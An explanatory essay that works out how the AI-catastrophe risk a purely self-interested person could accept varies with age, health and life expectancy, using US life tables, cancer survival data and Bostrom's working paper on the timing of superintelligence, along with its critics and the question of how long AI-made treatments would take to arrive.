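# How the AI catastrophe risk a self-interested person could accept varies with age, health and life expectancy

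## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Transformative AI is AI able to speed up science enough to change how long people live. Much of the literature calls it AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence. Its possible benefits include cures for most diseases and treatments that slow or reverse ageing. It could also cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills everyone. A person who cares only about their own life can weigh the benefits against this risk, because both can be measured in years of life, and ask how probable catastrophe would have to be before the AI was no longer worth having. The answer varies with age and health because people differ in how much life they have to lose and how long they can wait for the benefits.

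The three examples are a healthy 20-year-old, an 85-year-old, and a patient whose doctors expect them to live about six months. Suppose each of them could decide whether developers launch transformative AI today. If the launch goes well, they get a long and healthy life. If it goes badly, they die immediately, along with everyone else. If they refuse, they live out the life they would have had anyway.

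The breakeven catastrophe probability is the risk at which accepting and refusing leave a person exactly as well off. Take somebody who has 10 years left without AI and would have 40 if the AI worked out, and write p for the risk:

(1 − p) × 40 = 10, so p = 1 − 10/40 = 75%.

At a risk of 70 percent, the gamble gives this person 12 years on average, which is more than the 10 they would have without it. At 80 percent, the average falls to 8, so the gamble is no longer worth taking. A person's breakeven doesn't depend on how large they think the real risk is. Someone with a breakeven of 75 percent may believe that the real risk is 5 percent or 95 percent.

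### Measuring how much life is at stake

The *mortality hazard* is the rate per year at which people of a given age and health die at a given moment. For Americans aged 20 it is about 0.0007. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts the probability of dying between the 20th and 21st birthdays at 0.000714, or 1 in 1,400. That figure covers all 20-year-olds, sick and well, so the hazard for a healthy one should be slightly lower. A hazard is a rate, not a probability, so it can be larger than 1. A patient who has half a year left on average, and who faces the same danger every day, has a hazard of 2 per year, just as a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour on a ten-minute drive.

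The *survival probability*, written S(D), is the chance of still being alive after D years. It can be calculated from a life table, which shows how many of an imaginary group of 100,000 newborns are still alive at each age. In the table by Arias and colleagues, 43,776 reach 85 and 25,811 reach 90. Dividing the second number by the first gives an 85-year-old's S(5), about 59 percent. The same division for a 20-year-old gives 99.6 percent. For the patient with a steady hazard of 2, the chance of surviving one year is e⁻², about 14 percent.

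*Remaining life expectancy* is the average number of further years that people of a given age and health live. It is 59.7 years at age 20 and 6.7 years at 85. The third person has about half a year, which matches the US hospice rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. Under that rule, a doctor certifies that the patient's life expectancy is six months or less if the illness runs its normal course. Individuals vary widely around the average. About 41 percent of 85-year-olds die within five years, and about 23 percent are still alive at 95. The published figures also assume that death rates stay at their 2024 level, so they leave out any later medical advances, with or without AI.

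Life expectancy depends on the hazard at every future age, not just the current one. If the 20-year-old's hazard stayed at 0.000714 for ever, they could expect to live another 1/0.000714 years, or about 1,400. They can in fact expect about 60, because the hazard climbs steeply with age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the 1,400-year figure as his estimate of life expectancy if AI succeeds. His working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is the fullest treatment of the subject. He supposes that rejuvenation medicine, which nobody has yet invented, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. He regards this as conservative, since AI might also reduce deaths from accidents and infections.

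Years also differ in quality, so health economists count *quality-adjusted life-years*, or QALYs. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on which treatments are worth paying for, defines one QALY as a year in perfect health. Health is rated on a scale from 1 for full health to 0 for a state as bad as being dead, and ratings can go below 0 for states worse than that, according to UK government research. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that two years at 50 percent of full health also make one QALY. If the dying patient's health rates 0.5, their six months come to a quarter of a QALY.

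The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which a person cares less about a benefit because it comes later. NICE describes discounting in terms of costs and benefits having a higher value today than in the future. At 3 percent a year, a healthy year ten years from now counts for about 74 percent of a healthy year today, and one a century from now for about 5 percent. People often prefer to have good things early because they might not live to enjoy them later. Bostrom warns that it is easy to include this reason in the discount rate by mistake, which would count the same risk of death twice, since the survival probability already covers it.

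*Risk aversion over lifespan* means valuing each additional year less than the one before. A coin flip that either doubles a person's remaining life or kills them at once leaves their expected number of years unchanged, so someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to it. Bostrom thinks few people would take it, and that seems right. A breakeven risk calculated by counting every year equally is therefore probably too high for most people.

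### What self-interest leaves out

A self-interested person, in this calculation, counts only the length and quality of their own life. It makes no difference to them whether they die of a stroke or in a catastrophe that kills everyone. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic analysis of how extinction risk affects people's patience, shows formally that when preferences are purely selfish, a person's own death rate and the risk of human extinction make them impatient in the same way. The two risks differ for someone who cares about their descendants, because children can outlive a parent who dies of a stroke, but extinction would kill them too.

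Most people do care about their descendants and many other things. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of QALYs captures neither wish. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He added that he would not defend his paper's standpoint as the correct one, and that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

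Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist anyway. He asks what would be best for the whole present population, whose average remaining life he rounds to 40 years. This standpoint is wider than self-interest, but the self-interested calculation applies the same method to one member of that population at a time.

Another commenter noted that AI might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it. This possibility matters even to a perfectly selfish person, but a model whose worst outcome is a painless death valued at zero leaves it out. Anyone who gives such outcomes real weight would have a lower breakeven risk than the simple arithmetic gives. How much lower depends on how far below zero they rate those outcomes.

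The calculation also does not establish whether anyone may impose the risk on others. If a dying patient's breakeven is very high, a dangerous launch could be good for that patient, but that alone does not entitle the patient, or a company acting in the patient's name, to expose several billion other people to the danger. Bostrom similarly notes that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy, partly because nobody has full control over when the technology arrives.

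### Where the question came from

The point that selfishness raises the acceptable risk predates Bostrom's paper. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) models how much AI risk humanity should accept. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and he worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

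In 2023 a LessWrong user writing as "disturbance" described wanting AGI to arrive at the last moment that would still save the user and the people close to them, leaving as much time as possible for caution. Hardly anyone discussed such a wish openly, disturbance wrote, although it seemed consistent and close to how most people value their own lives. Disturbance also noted that the preferred date depends on life expectancy, so people of different ages would want different dates. The post contained no model. Disturbance wanted feedback on these points, and especially hoped to gauge how many people secretly held the same view.

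Bostrom's working paper supplied the models. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared its abstract in February 2026, and critics soon replied. One critic, the Swedish mathematician Häggström, noted in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom still thought a premature superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction, and that his conclusion rested on the size of the potential gains. Bostrom's confidence differs slightly between versions of the text. In the working paper, it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this only "becomes plausible", and a preface advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The weaker wording is better because so much depends on the assumed 1,400 years.

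### Surgery or Russian roulette

The paper's best-known passage replaces a comparison to Russian roulette with a different one. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argued that nobody can reliably explain, predict or verify what a superintelligent system will do, so the problem of controlling one has no solution. They wrote that even a "safer" AI would amount to playing Russian roulette with humanity, "with a live round in almost every chamber".

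Bostrom holds that the AI gamble differs from Russian roulette in two ways. Someone who declines roulette goes on living as before, but the people who would decline the AI gamble are going to die anyway. Surviving roulette also wins a player nothing, whereas survivors of the AI gamble might gain a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recently published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

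His alternative is a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient might live for several more months, with a daily risk of a fatal heart attack that is small but grows and accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk over a few hours, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk and delayed benefits, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon become available. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the AI decision, where progress in AI safety corresponds to the arrival of a better surgeon.

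The surgical comparison corrects a real fault in the Russian roulette comparison, which treats refusal as safe. But it doesn't change the size of the risk. If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right that loss of control is almost certain, almost nobody survives the operation, and the decision depends on whether that risk is above or below the patient's breakeven. Surgeons can also usually give a death rate from earlier operations, but no such rate exists for superintelligence because nobody has launched one before.

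The surgery analogy also fits the three people unequally. It describes the dying patient almost literally and the 85-year-old fairly well. It fits the 20-year-old least well, because untreated ageing would typically take about sixty years to kill them, and few surgeons would rush to operate on such a patient.

Consent is a separate issue, because a heart patient decides whether to accept the risk of their own operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a long-standing critic of the AI race, raised this issue when he accused governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He objects to companies making that decision for everyone else, so a lower risk or a larger benefit would not answer his objection.

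### Now or never, sooner or later

The heart patient must decide whether to have the operation at all and whether to have it this week. The AI question has the same two parts.

In the now-or-never version, the choice is between launching AI today and never having it. The *now-or-never breakeven* is the risk of catastrophe at which the two options are equally good for the person. Calculating it requires their remaining life expectancy without AI and an estimate of the life they would have if AI succeeded. The pace of safety research doesn't affect the result, because waiting is not an option.

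In the sooner-or-later version, AI is coming in any case, and the choice is when to launch it. Waiting makes the launch safer, but the person may die during the wait. The *launch-now threshold* is the risk below which launching today is better than waiting for AI to become safer. It depends on the person's probability of surviving the wait and on the *rate of safety progress*, the fraction by which each year of waiting reduces the probability of catastrophe. If that rate is 10 percent a year, a risk of 20 percent today falls to 18 percent after one year and to 16.2 percent after two. In exchange for the first year's reduction of two percentage points, the 20-year-old accepts a chance of about 0.07 percent of dying during that year, and the patient accepts a chance of about 86 percent.

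Both versions treat the launch as a single event on a single day. Bostrom concedes that the real process may be gradual and spread over many systems, but expects the same trade-offs to apply. His basic model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds. In practice there would be a *treatment lag*, the time between the arrival of transformative AI and a treatment that reaches the patient. A two-year lag would barely matter to the 20-year-old, but the patient with six months to live would most likely die before the treatment arrived, even if the launch went well.

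## Find the person's chance of surviving each coming year

The only danger in waiting for AI, or for a treatment that AI makes possible, is that the person might die first. A life table gives the chance of surviving the wait for someone in ordinary health. For someone with a terminal illness, the best guide is how long earlier patients with the same disease survived.

### How to read a life table

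The newest official life table for the United States, by Arias and colleagues, is a period table, which uses 2024 death rates for every age. They distinguish this from a cohort table, which follows the people born in one year until the last of them dies and so takes more than a century to complete.

The row for age 85 shows how the columns are related. Of the 100,000 imaginary newborns, 43,776 reach their 85th birthday. Their chance of dying within the year is 0.078467, so 3,435 die and 40,341 reach 86. The 43,776 people live another 293,821 years in total, and dividing by 43,776 gives the life expectancy of 6.7 years.

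This table groups everyone over 100 together, so it can't show how many 85-year-olds reach 105. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses death rates from 2023, continues to age 119.

| | Chance of dying within a year | Remaining life expectancy (years) | Alive after 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 20 | 1 in 973 | 57.4 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
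| Woman, 20 | 1 in 2,604 | 62.1 | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| Man, 50 | 1 in 204 | 30.3 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 93.2% | 79.7% |
| Woman, 50 | 1 in 344 | 33.7 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 86.8% |
| Man, 70 | 1 in 45 | 14.9 | 97.8% | 87.7% | 71.6% | 27.5% |
| Woman, 70 | 1 in 69 | 16.9 | 98.6% | 91.6% | 79.1% | 37.8% |
| Man, 85 | 1 in 11 | 6.1 | 90.9% | 54.5% | 18.6% | 0.2% |
| Woman, 85 | 1 in 14 | 7.1 | 93.0% | 62.1% | 26.0% | 0.5% |

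*Own calculations from the tables by Arias and colleagues, except the 20-year figures at age 85, which use the Social Security Administration table.*

The relative difference between men's and women's death rates is largest among the young. A 20-year-old man is 2.7 times as likely to die within the year as a woman of the same age, but at 85 the ratio is 1.3. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years uses the combined death rate for both sexes. The same calculation gives about 970 years at a young man's death rate and 2,600 at a young woman's.

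The 20-year figures at age 85 are the least certain because they depend on death probabilities past age 100. Beyond that age, the yearly death probability for men in the Social Security table rises by almost exactly 5 percent with each year of age. Real deaths are never that regular, so these entries evidently come from a formula.

Life expectancy at birth is 79.0 years in the United States, 79.6 in Europe, 64.4 in Africa and 73.8 worldwide, according to INED's *All countries*, a table from France's demographic institute based on United Nations data. These figures exaggerate the differences between adults, because part of the gap comes from deaths in infancy. About 26 of every 1,000 babies worldwide die before their first birthday, compared with fewer than 6 in the United States. A 20-year-old has already survived infancy, so the right figure for them is the remaining life expectancy at 20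 in their own country.

A period table is also somewhat pessimistic for young people, since death rates may keep falling even without AI. Maleh and Bosley (2023), in *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers Who Attain Age 20*, projected that 13 percent of insured American workers who turned 20 in 2023 would die before normal retirement age. In the 2024 period table, 17 percent of 20-year-olds die before 67. This difference is partly because insured workers are healthier than the population as a whole. The difference hardly matters over a wait of 10 or 20 years, because few 20-year-olds die in that time by either estimate.

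### How fast the danger rises with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that adult death rates climb roughly exponentially. His law gives the hazard at age x as

h(x) = a × e^(bx),

where a sets the overall level and b the speed of the climb. In the 2024 US table, the yearly death rate rises from 0.39 percent at 50 to 7.8 percent at 85. That is a twentyfold increase in 35 years, or a doubling about every eight years, which makes b about 0.087. Adding up the rising hazard over D years gives the survival probability:

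S(D) = exp[−(h/b) × (e^(bD) − 1)],

where h is the hazard at the starting age. For a 50-year-old with a hazard of 0.0039, the formula gives an 81 percent chance of living another 20 years. The life table gives 83 percent.

The law is less accurate for young people. The same curve, extended back to age 20, predicts a hazard of about 0.0003, less than half the actual rate of 0.0007. Accidents, violence and other causes that have little to do with ageing account for much of the difference, and actuaries often add a constant to the formula to cover them. The chance of dying within a year is lowest at age 10, at about 1 in 10,000.

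The hazard rises with age, so one divided by life expectancy is a poor estimate of its current level. For the 20-year-old, 1/59.7 gives 0.017 per year, about 23 times the true rate, because most 20-year-olds will die half a century or more from now. This shortcut implies a 15 percent chance of dying within ten years, compared with 0.9 percent in the table. For the 85-year-old, 1/6.7 gives 0.149, less than twice the true rate, because most 85-year-olds will die fairly soon. In a model of when to launch AI, the shortcut greatly overstates how dangerous waiting is for young people.

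### Adjusting for a terminal illness

Cancer registries often publish *relative survival*, which leaves out deaths from other causes. Multiplying it by the survival probability from a life table puts those deaths back in. Five-year relative survival for pancreatic cancer is 43.6 percent if doctors find the tumour before it spreads and 3.4 percent once it has reached distant parts of the body, according to *Statistics at a Glance* from the US National Cancer Institute's SEER programme. In about half of all patients, the cancer has already spread that far at diagnosis. An average 70-year-old has a 90 percent chance of living five years, so a 70-year-old whose pancreatic cancer has spread that far has about a 3.1 percent chance (3.4 percent × 0.90). The correction is negligible for a 30-year-old patient.

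A single number such as "eight months" can mislead about survival with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. CBTRUS's *Glioblastoma Awareness Day* (2026), a fact sheet from the US brain tumour registry, gives an "average survival time" of eight months after diagnosis. It also reports that 43 percent of patients are alive after one year, 7 percent after five and 4.4 percent after ten. The eight months is almost certainly the median, the time by which half the patients have died, because NAACCR, the association of North American cancer registries, gives a median of eight months. The mean is longer because a few patients live for many years. Counting only survival in the first ten years, a smooth curve through the published figures gives a mean of about 20 months, and the most pessimistic curve that fits them gives nearly 12.

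The hazard for these patients falls over time, whereas under Gompertz's law it rises. It averages about 0.84 per year in the first year after diagnosis, 0.45 over the next four years and 0.09 over the five after that. About 1 patient in 14 is alive after five years, compared with about 1 in 180 if the hazard had stayed at the level implied by the median survival of eight months.

Some people in that long tail never had glioblastoma. Milos, Ehinger and colleagues (2026), in *Has Glioblastoma Five- and Ten-Year Survival Been Affected by New Treatment Algorithms*, reviewed the records of Swedish patients who had survived five years after diagnosis. In the southeastern region, 15 of 38 such survivors had been misdiagnosed. Excluding the misdiagnosed patients lowered ten-year survival there from 2.2 percent to 0.8 percent.

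The lower figure is the right one for medical research, but the higher one is arguably more relevant to a patient whose diagnosis nobody has double-checked, because the chance that the doctors are wrong is part of that patient's chance of living. Some patients with confirmed diagnoses also survive for years. In the same region, five-year survival among confirmed cases rose from 1.0 percent in the 1990s to 4.7 percent in 2010–2015, although ten-year survival did not improve.

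### How far to trust a doctor's forecast

The third reference person has a prognosis of about six months, and such forecasts are often wrong. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covers 42 studies. When clinicians chose from a list of time ranges, they picked the right one between 23 and 78 percent of the time, depending on the study. When they named a length of time, the median forecast ranged from 86 days too short to 93 days too long. They tended to do better when they estimated the probability of surviving to a given date. In those studies, if one patient survived to the date and another did not, clinicians had given the survivor the higher probability about three times in four.

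Doctors don't err consistently in one direction. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists forecast how long 200 patients would live. Median survival was 7.6 months, close to the reference patient's prognosis. The forecasts were accurate for a third of the patients, too pessimistic for 43.5 percent and too optimistic for 23 percent. Doctors' confidence in a forecast was not significantly related to its accuracy. In a Japanese study of 2,036 patients, doctors were more often too optimistic. According to the review *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer*, 35 percent of the study's forecasts came within about a third of the actual survival time, and 45 percent were too long. The Japanese patients were all in palliative care, and many were presumably nearer death than the outpatients, which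 may explain part of the difference.

Even imminent death is hard to foresee. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covered 1,833 people with incurable cancer. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right 77 percent of the time, but they predicted only 37 percent of the deaths that occurred within a week. *Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life*, an analysis of urgent care records, suggests that forecasts of "weeks" or "months" are weak too. Clinicians in that study were better at identifying patients with less than 14 days or more than a year to live.

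These errors change the survival curve even when they cancel out on average. Suppose a doctor tells two patients that they have six months to live. Each faces a constant monthly risk of death, but one patient's risk implies an average survival of three months and the other's implies nine. The average across both is still six months, but a patient who doesn't know which risk they face has a 3.5 percent chance of being alive after two years, compared with 1.8 percent if both faced the same risk. A patient with an uncertain prognosis therefore has a better chance of surviving a long wait than the average alone implies.

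### Separating age from illness

Older people are usually closer to death, but a 30-year-old with glioblastoma will probably die sooner than a healthy 85-year-old. An average American of 30 has 50.3 years left and a 98 percent chance of living another ten. With glioblastoma, if the 30-year-old does as well as the average patient, the chance of living one year is 43 percent, five years 7 percent and ten years 4.4 percent. For an average 85-year-old, the same chances are 92, 59 and 23 percent, and a healthy one should do better still, since those figures include people who are already ill. Patients aged 20 to 39 have the best glioblastoma survival of any age group, according to *Analysis of epidemiology and nomogram construction for prediction and clinical decision-making*, but their advantage is probably too small to close the gap. Over the next decade, then, a delay is more dangerous for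 the younger person.

After about 20 years, a glioblastoma patient may be more likely to still be alive than someone who was 85 at the start. About 0.4 percent of 85-year-olds reach 105. Milos and colleagues found a median survival of 18 years among the Swedish glioblastoma patients who survived at least ten years.

A cure for one cancer could give the 30-year-old roughly fifty more years, but the 85-year-old would need treatments for ageing itself to gain a similar amount.

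### Survival probabilities for the three people

The 20-year-old and the 85-year-old in the table below have the average death rates for their age, with both sexes combined. The table includes two versions of the patient. The first has a constant hazard of 2 per year, which gives an average survival of six months.

The second version has a *median* of six months and a long tail. It assumes that 5 percent of such patients face a hazard of death of only 0.09 per year, the rate seen in glioblastoma patients between five and ten years after diagnosis, and that the other 95 percent face a steady hazard of about 1.5 per year. This puts five-year survival at 3.2 percent, close to SEER's figure for metastatic pancreatic cancer. That may be too high, because the registries count from diagnosis and many people with a six-month prognosis are further into their illness. The 5 percent with the lower hazard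 account for nearly half of the average survival of 14 months.

| | Remaining life expectancy | Alive after 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 59.7 years | 99.96% | 99.93% | 99.85% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| 85-year-old | 6.7 years | 96% | 92.2% | 84.0% | 59.0% | 23.1% | 0.4% |
| Patient, steady hazard | 6 months | 37% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
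| Patient, long tail | 14 months | 50% | 26% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 0.8% |

*Own calculations. The first two rows use the 2024 table by Arias and colleagues, with the Social Security Administration table for the 85-year-old's 20-year figure. The last two use the hazards stated above.*

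## Calculate the breakeven for AI now or never

When the choice is now or never, the year-by-year survival probabilities matter only through the remaining life expectancy. Write L₀ for a person's life expectancy without AI and L₁ for their life expectancy if the launch succeeds. At a catastrophe risk of p, launching gives them (1 − p) × L₁ years on average and refusing gives them L₀. The now-or-never breakeven, where the two are equal, is

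p = 1 − L₀/L₁.

The fraction L₀/L₁ is the smallest chance of success that makes the gamble worth taking. Someone who would live ten times as long with AI needs at least a one-in-ten chance of success, so their breakeven risk of catastrophe is 90 percent. The formula weights every year of life equally. Discounting and risk aversion would lower the breakeven, and a better quality of life after AI would raise it.

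### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years and L₁ at 1,400. Dividing L₀ by L₁ gives 2.9 percent, and subtracting that from 100 percent gives a breakeven of 97.1 percent.

Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the difference. This slightly underestimates the years remaining, because a 30-year-old has already survived the dangers of childhood. The error has little effect on the breakeven, which would be 96.8 percent if the true average were 45.

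The 1,400-year life expectancy assumes that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom puts that rate at 0.05 to 0.08 percent a year in rich countries. A rate of 0.05 percent would give a life expectancy of 2,000 years and a breakeven of 98 percent, while 0.08 percent would give 1,250 years and 96.8 percent.

So the 97 percent survives large errors in either number. It depends much more on the assumption that AI would stop ageing altogether. Bostrom has a second table without that assumption, in which AI adds only 20 years and people live another 60 instead of 40. The breakeven is then 33.3 percent. (If life after AI were also twice as good as life now, his two figures would be 98.6 and 66.7 percent, and if it were ten times as good, 99.7 and 93.3 percent.)

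Bostrom also writes the condition in terms of mortality hazards, as p = 1 − m₁/m₀, where m₀ is the hazard before AI and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch. The two versions agree when hazards are constant, because life expectancy is then one divided by the hazard. They differ for a real 20-year-old, whose hazard today is already about 0.0007, the same as m₁, so the hazard version gives a breakeven of zero. A 20-year-old would still benefit from a successful launch because their hazard would stop rising, but only the life expectancy version includes that benefit.

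L₀ could also be higher for young people, because medical research would continue without transformative AI. One LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom treats advances in biotechnology as a side check when they might save people without the gamble. Suppose ordinary research gives a 20-year-old a 10 percent chance of living to benefit from an end to ageing. Their L₀ would be 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,400, or 194 years, and their breakeven would fall from 96 to 86 percent. An 85-year-old has too little time left for this to make much difference.

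### Why a modest gain separates the three people

The three people have about 60, 6 and 0.5 years left. (Six is close to the figure for an American man of 85; the average for both sexes is 6.7.) If AI adds G years to a person's life expectancy, L₁ is L₀ + G and the breakeven becomes

p = G/(L₀ + G).

| Years gained if AI succeeds | 20-year-old | 85-year-old | Patient with six months |
|---|---|---|---|
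| 1 | 1.6% | 14% | 67% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 45% | 91% |
| 20 | 25% | 77% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 1,400 | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

*Own calculations. They assume that treatment is available on the day of the launch and that a catastrophe kills everyone.*

With 1,400 years to gain, all three breakevens are within about four percentage points. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so in practice the three would nearly always make the same choice. For example, they would all accept a 90 percent risk. With 20 years to gain, they would disagree at any risk between 25 and 98 percent, a range that includes many published estimates.

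When the gain is huge, the three people still need very different chances of success. The 20-year-old needs about 1 in 24, the 85-year-old 1 in 234 and the patient 1 in 2,800. The highest and lowest differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but all three are small, so the catastrophe risks these people could accept are all close to 100 percent. The gap in acceptable risk between the 20-year-old and the patient is widest, at 83 percentage points, when AI adds about five and a half years.

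Assuming equal gains simplifies the comparison, but real treatments would help some people more than others. If AI cured a 30-year-old patient's cancer and did nothing else, the patient might gain 50 years and have a breakeven of 99 percent. A healthy 20-year-old might gain three years from the same cure, by avoiding cancer later in life, and would have a breakeven of about 5 percent.

People will also be unsure how large the gain would be. The breakeven then depends on the average across possible outcomes, and even a small chance of a very long life can raise that average a lot. Suppose the 20-year-old thinks a successful launch has a 10 percent chance of giving them 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of adding 20. Their L₁ is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 80, or 212 years, and their breakeven is 72 percent instead of 25 percent. The formula counts every year equally, so anyone who finds that jump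 implausible probably values the later centuries less.

### When the treatment comes late

The table assumes that treatment is ready on launch day. If there is a treatment lag, a person benefits only if they live through it. Write s for their chance of doing so. On average they gain s × G years instead of G, and the breakeven becomes

p = sG/(L₀ + sG).

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a 2023 forum post by a pseudonymous writer born in 2001, models the time between AGI and a solution to ageing as an exponential distribution with an average of five years. The chance of a solution arriving in the next month therefore stays the same for as long as it hasn't arrived. A five-year average means a rate of 0.2 per year, and the patient's hazard of death is 2 per year, so the chance that treatment comes before death is 0.2/(0.2 + 2), or about 9 percent.

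That reduces the patient's 20-year gain to an average of 1.8 years, and their breakeven from 98 percent to 1.8/(0.5 + 1.8), about 78 percent. The 85-year-old has roughly a 61 percent chance of living to be treated, which lowers their breakeven from 77 to 67 percent. The 20-year-old's breakeven stays at 25 percent. The lag also matters little to the young in the post's own simulation, where the writer had only a 1 percent chance of surviving AGI and then dying before anyone solved ageing.

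For the patient, though, the average lag matters much less than the chance of a very short one. If the lag follows an exponential distribution with a five-year average, treatment has a 10 percent chance of arriving within six months. Almost all of the patient's 78 percent comes from such early arrivals, as a comparison with other distributions with the same average shows.

| Treatment lag (the average is five years in all but the first row) | Chance the patient lives to be treated | Breakeven if AI adds 20 years | Breakeven if AI adds 1,400 years |
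|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 99.96% |
| Could end at any time | 9% | 78% | 99.6% |
| At least one year | 1.5% | 38% | 98% |
| At least two years | 0.3% | 9% | 88% |
| Exactly five years | 0.005% | 0.2% | 11% |

*Own calculations for a patient with a steady hazard of 2 per year. In the third and fourth rows, an exponential wait follows the minimum.*

In the last row, the person closest to death has the least reason to gamble, because the patient would be risking their last six months for a treatment they will almost certainly not live to receive. The 85-year-old, who has a better than even chance of living five more years, would still accept a risk of about 64 percent for a 20-year gain. The long-tailed version of the patient has a higher breakeven than the steady one, because 3.2 percent of long-tailed patients are alive after five years. With a lag of exactly five years, their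 breakeven is about 35 percent for a 20-year gain and 97 percent for a 1,400-year gain.

### How soon cures could arrive

The five-year average is a guess, as the forum post acknowledges. It is based on the idea that solving ageing takes a certain amount of intellectual labour, which AGI would make much cheaper. A commenter called this "almost certainly false", because experiments on ageing require people to age.

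Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a prominent optimist, wrote the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which, as Häggström summarises it, he imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. More recently, he suggested in an interview that clinical trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that Amodei has confused how likely a drug is to work with how long it takes to find out. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed. AI might raise that share a great deal without shortening the trials, because researchers must still recruit patients and wait to see what happens to them.

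Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Drug developers can test candidates on rats that lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in these rats predict results in humans so well that 84 percent of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58 percent across all diseases. The trials are still long because fractures are rare even among people at high risk. A typical final-stage trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, since showing that a treatment reduces deaths or prolongs health would mean following many people for decades.

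A reader commenting on the website of Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, argues the opposite, that nobody needs a 15-year study to see that a new drug works if every patient who takes it is perfectly healthy within months. This is a fair point about drugs that visibly reverse a disease, and it might apply to rejuvenation if an 85-year-old regained the strength and memory of a 40-year-old. But it doesn't apply to a drug that only slows ageing in a healthy 20-year-old, because there would be no visible effect for decades.

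The lag would therefore probably differ between the three people. Researchers can quickly tell that a drug works when the patients in a trial have six months to live, because the untreated patients soon die. Teslo expects investors to favour cancer over ageing for much the same reason. The patient may get the fastest trials but has the least time to wait for them. The 85-year-old needs the treatments that take longest to test.

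AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reproduces the normal lengths of clinical trials given by the FDA, the US drug regulator: several months for the first phase, several months to two years for the second, and one to four years for the third. All three take roughly two to six and a half years, not counting the drug's discovery or the FDA's review. If the patient had to wait for all three phases, their breakeven would be near the bottom of the table. Joining an early trial could shorten the wait to months, though many drugs at that stage turn out not to work.

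Estimates of the time AI can save today are modest. Bringing a new drug from research to approval in the United States often takes 12 to 15 years, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). AI could cut this by about three years, half of them in the discovery phase, according to an estimate in *Must AI cure cancer?*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*. Neither figure is a forecast for superintelligence, but they suggest that more intelligence alone removes only part of the delay.

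Experiments set another limit. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) that researchers have no practical way to scale up measurements of how long a primate lives. The same article says AlphaFold, the AI system that predicted the shapes of human proteins, is a poor guide to curing cancer because it learned from a large, clean collection of structures that biologists had already worked out. No such collection exists for how tumours evolve inside a living body. Amodei's answer is to reform regulation so that regulators are ready to quickly approve the many treatments he expects to "work really well out of the blue".

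Nobody has yet shown that any drug slows human ageing, but there is an encouraging sign from rentosertib, a drug Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a fatal scarring disease of the lungs. Researchers applied six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from proteins, to 43 patients in a trial. All six gave younger readings after 12 weeks on the drug, according to The News International's *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (2026). But relieving a serious lung disease might itself make a patient's blood look younger, and Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, stresses the need to separate this effect from slower ageing.

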